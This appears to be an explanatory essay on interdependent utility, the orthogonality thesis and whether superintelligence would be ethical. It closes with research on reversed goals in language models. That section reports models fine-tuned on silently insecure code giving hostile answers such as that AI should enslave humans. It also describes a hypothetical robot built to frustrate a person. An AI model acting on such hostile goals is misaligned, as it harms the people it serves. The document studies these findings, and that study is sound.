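U_B = x_B + b·U_A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U_A = x_A + a·x_B + ab·U_A, and therefore

U_A = (x_A + a·x_B)/(1 − ab)

The table uses x_A = 4 and x_B = 10.

| Feelings | *a* | *b* | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cares about the other | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| They like each other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 16 |
| They dislike each other | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.33 | 10.67 |
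| Ann likes Ben, who dislikes her | 0.5 | −0.5 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Jamison interprets such results as the end of a process in which people keep adjusting to each other's feelings. If Ann and Ben like each other, her utility goes from 4 to 9, 10 and 11.25, and approaches 12. If they dislike each other, her utility goes from 4 to −1, 0 and −1.25, and approaches −1.33, while Ben's utility ends slightly above 10 because he enjoys her misery.

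### Feelings that are too strong

The formula fails when *ab* = 1, because it then divides by 0. If both weights are 1, Ann's utility must be 4 more than Ben's, and his must be 10 more than hers. Weights of −1 also lead to a contradiction, unless x_A and x_B are equal, in which case there are infinitely many solutions.

Beyond that point the formula gives answers again, but they make little sense. With weights of 2, Ann's utility is −8, and raising x_A by 1 lowers it by a third of a point. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call a solution of this kind absurd. In it, two people who enjoy their own good fortune and each other's would both be better off with less. With weights of −2, raising x_A by 1 also lowers Ann's utility by a third of a point.

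*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) uses the condition *ab* < 1, which limits how strongly two people can both love or both hate each other. If one loves and the other hates, *ab* is negative, so the condition allows feelings of any strength. Jamison's process of adjustment needs a stricter condition to settle. With weights of 2 and −2, the formula gives Ann a utility of 4.8, but the adjustments grow each round, so her utility doesn't settle there. For larger groups, *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies when such equations give each person a unique utility function. It uses dominant-diagonal matrices, roughly those in which each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row.

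When feelings are mutual, the formula breaks down at the same strength for love and hate, because reversing both signs leaves *ab* unchanged. Both also require a common scale, because a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 on Ben's utility means nothing until someone has decided how to compare his utility with Ann's.

Ray and Vohra also prove a theorem that holds whether people's feelings toward one another are positive or negative. It applies when people affect one another only through how well off they are, and these effects don't amplify one another without limit. If nobody can gain by changing only their own action, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other combination of actions would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

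Pareto optimality counts spiteful pleasure as a benefit, so the theorem doesn't imply that hate is as good as love. Jamison gives an example from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can each cooperate or defect. Both get 0 if they cooperate and −6 if they both defect. One player is selfish, and the other cares mainly about doing better than the opponent, with a weight of ⅓ on their own payoff and −⅔ on the opponent's utility. When both defect, the competitive player's utility is ⅓ × (−6) + ⅔ × 6 = 2. Mutual cooperation would lower that to 0, so mutual defection is no longer inefficient, even though both players lose 6. The formula represents the competitive player's goal, but someone who thinks such pleasures shouldn't count has to add that judgment separately.

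### Where helping and harming differ

It often seems easier to harm someone than to help them. Suppose Ann's dinner depends on ten independent things, each with a 95% chance of going right. Her chance of success is about 60%. A helpful robot that guarantees one of them raises that chance to 63%, while a hostile robot that ruins one lowers it to 0. The hostile robot needs to know only one thing the dinner depends on.

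For other aims, helping is easier than hindering. If Ann wants to get a message to her mother and could phone, write, email or ask a neighbour, a helpful robot needs to keep only one of these options open, while a hostile robot has to block them all. The difference arises because the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B", and the negation of "A or B" is "not A and not B". Negating a goal therefore turns an easy task into a hard one as often as the reverse.

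A good life, like the dinner, depends on many things, including health, friends and work, and losing any of them can do great damage. So frustrating one of Ann's aims is probably easier than securing everything that is good for her, but that compares a small harm with a large benefit. Breaking her cup and bringing her tea are both simple, and neither requires a theory of her welfare.

Lasting and deliberate harm is a complicated goal, because a robot whose goal was to make Ann's whole life go as badly as possible would need to know as much about her as one whose goal was to make it go well. It would have to keep her alive, find out what she minds most, notice when she gets used to a misfortune, and deal with friends who try to help. If it had goal 6, it would also have to keep her hopeful enough to go on trying.

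An indifferent goal is simpler than a beneficial or malicious one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, says that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with human-like values. Any harm the sand-counting AI did to people would be a side effect. A designer who can't describe what is good for Ann can still build an indifferent machine by accident, but would struggle to build one that aimed to give her the worst possible life.

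### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, so being very intelligent would not itself make an agent abandon a malicious goal that a designer had given it. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions, such as an agent that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also stresses that the thesis is about what is possible, not how easy it is to give an agent a particular goal.

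Armstrong defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents with nearly any final goal can exist. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He argues partly from AIXI, which works with any reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine an agent with its powers trying to design a practical machine that pursues some goal *G*. Anyone who denies the thesis for *G* must hold that even this designer would fail.

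Armstrong also argues from threats. A person with a gun to their head may put all their intelligence into a task they care nothing about. He suggests that one part of a program could control another in the same way, by punishing or erasing it when progress towards *G* stops. The part that makes the threats only needs to measure progress, so it can be quite simple.

His argument from oracles applies most directly to goal 6. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone could build one, they could attach it to an ordinary program with the goal *G*, which would query the oracle about each available action and choose the one that best achieves *G*. The questions "Would this make Ann succeed?" and "Would this make Ann fail?" require the same prediction, so a system that could answer one could presumably answer the other.

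These arguments make it very plausible that intelligent malicious agents are possible. They provide much less evidence about how often such agents would arise, because Armstrong's claim concerns which agents can exist, not what any particular way of building them would produce.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument about dangerous AI relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals. But warnings about superintelligence describe a system that surpasses people in nearly every respect, which would include the ability to reflect on its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as pointless, and a system with far greater general intelligence should be able to do so too.

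In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that being able to revise a goal is different from having a motive to do it. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics. But adopting a better goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so the change would be a mistake by the machine's present standard.

Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be motivated to do it. This might seem to imply that a superintelligence would have to act on moral truths, if there are any and it knew them. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills, an internalist can conclude that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, but people have still been killed.

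Dung's reply works if the agent has a definite final goal by which it can judge any change. It's not clear that people have one, and they do revise their goals. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be more like the drives to eat and breathe, which they don't revise, or that people may differ from machines in this respect. Resolving the dispute then depends on how definite a machine's goals would be.

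### Petersen's case for ethical superintelligence

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen argues that complex goals would not be definite at first. Nobody can write them out in full, so a machine would have to work out the details of its own goal. He thinks it would do this by looking for coherence among its goals and beliefs. For instance, it couldn't keep a goal that both required and prohibited paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres.

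Coherence alone may not make an agent ethical. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering could apparently be perfectly coherent. Petersen therefore adds an argument about what makes someone the same agent over time.

Petersen's argument starts from a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street works out how someone like this, whom she calls Hortense, would have to live. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes, she will be horrified and cancel. She might therefore hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and would have to allow for her Tuesday self knowing the whole plan. To Petersen, this looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference, because a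 coherent agent has to be able to count on its future selves.

For software, however, it is unclear who counts as a future self. A program can copy itself, and a copy may pursue the goal as well as the original would. Bostrom suggests that it may sometimes be better to tell such agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories, and calls the resulting units "teleological threads". Petersen extends these threads back to a machine's designers, who directed it towards their goal just as it directs its successors towards its own. Their intentions therefore help determine what the machine's goal is. On this view, a paperclip machine would infer that people want paperclips for holding paper, and would make a useful number of them.

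Petersen thinks a machine designed by a mad scientist bent on revenge would see no sharp line between her goals and those of the other people who shaped her. It would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which he regards as more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, because the argument needs six claims to all be true: five that he finds in Bostrom's work and the one he adds about designers. If the claims were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, there would be about a 30% chance that all six were true. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the dimensions, a machine would have nothing to work out, and people would still be in serious trouble.

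The weakest step in Petersen's argument seems to be the one from considering other people's goals to supporting them. A robot with goal 6 already considers Ann's goals but gives them a negative weight, which is coherent. If it asked why its designer wanted her to fail, the answer might change its behaviour. For example, if Ann had asked for a tough chess opponent, the robot should beat her at chess and not interfere with her cakes. But if the designer hated her, learning this would only make the malicious goal more precise. Petersen needs a further reason why the robot should give Ann's own wishes a positive weight, and the lack of a sharp line between her and the designer doesn't obviously provide one.

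### Reversed goals in trained models

A small change can reverse a goal, as an accident at the AI company OpenAI shows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a language model with rewards based on people's ratings of its text. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluently. Because the raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

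The reward had captured what people disliked as well as what they liked, and a single error swapped the two. This supports the symmetry claim for a learned reward. It isn't an example of malice, because the model was learning to produce text that would get low ratings, and the reward didn't measure whether any reader was worse off.

A later experiment is more puzzling because nobody reversed a sign. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. One of these models then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The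 code was the same, so the model seems to have learned something about the intention behind it. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

Researchers have also looked for what changes inside such models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern in these numbers that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a direction for evil behaviour by comparing the model's internal activity when it did and didn't display the trait. Adding the direction made the model's answers more malicious, and subtracting it made them less so. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature with a similar influence on models trained on bad examples. Further training on a few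 hundred harmless examples undid most of the change.

Adding and subtracting a direction resembles changing the sign of a goal, and these results suggest that helpful and harmful behaviour use many of the same internal mechanisms. But a persona is a style of character, and the model may have learned it from villains in its training text. A model that talks about enslaving humanity may be imitating such a character without planning to make anyone worse off. None of these experiments required a model to find out what a particular person wanted and prevent it.

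A closer test of goal 6 would use a simulated person whose goal the researchers had chosen. They could train one copy of a model to help that person and another to obstruct them, then look for an internal estimate of the person's goal in each copy. If editing this estimate changed what one copy helped with and what the other obstructed, the helpful and obstructive goals would share a representation of the person's aims but differ in how the model used it.
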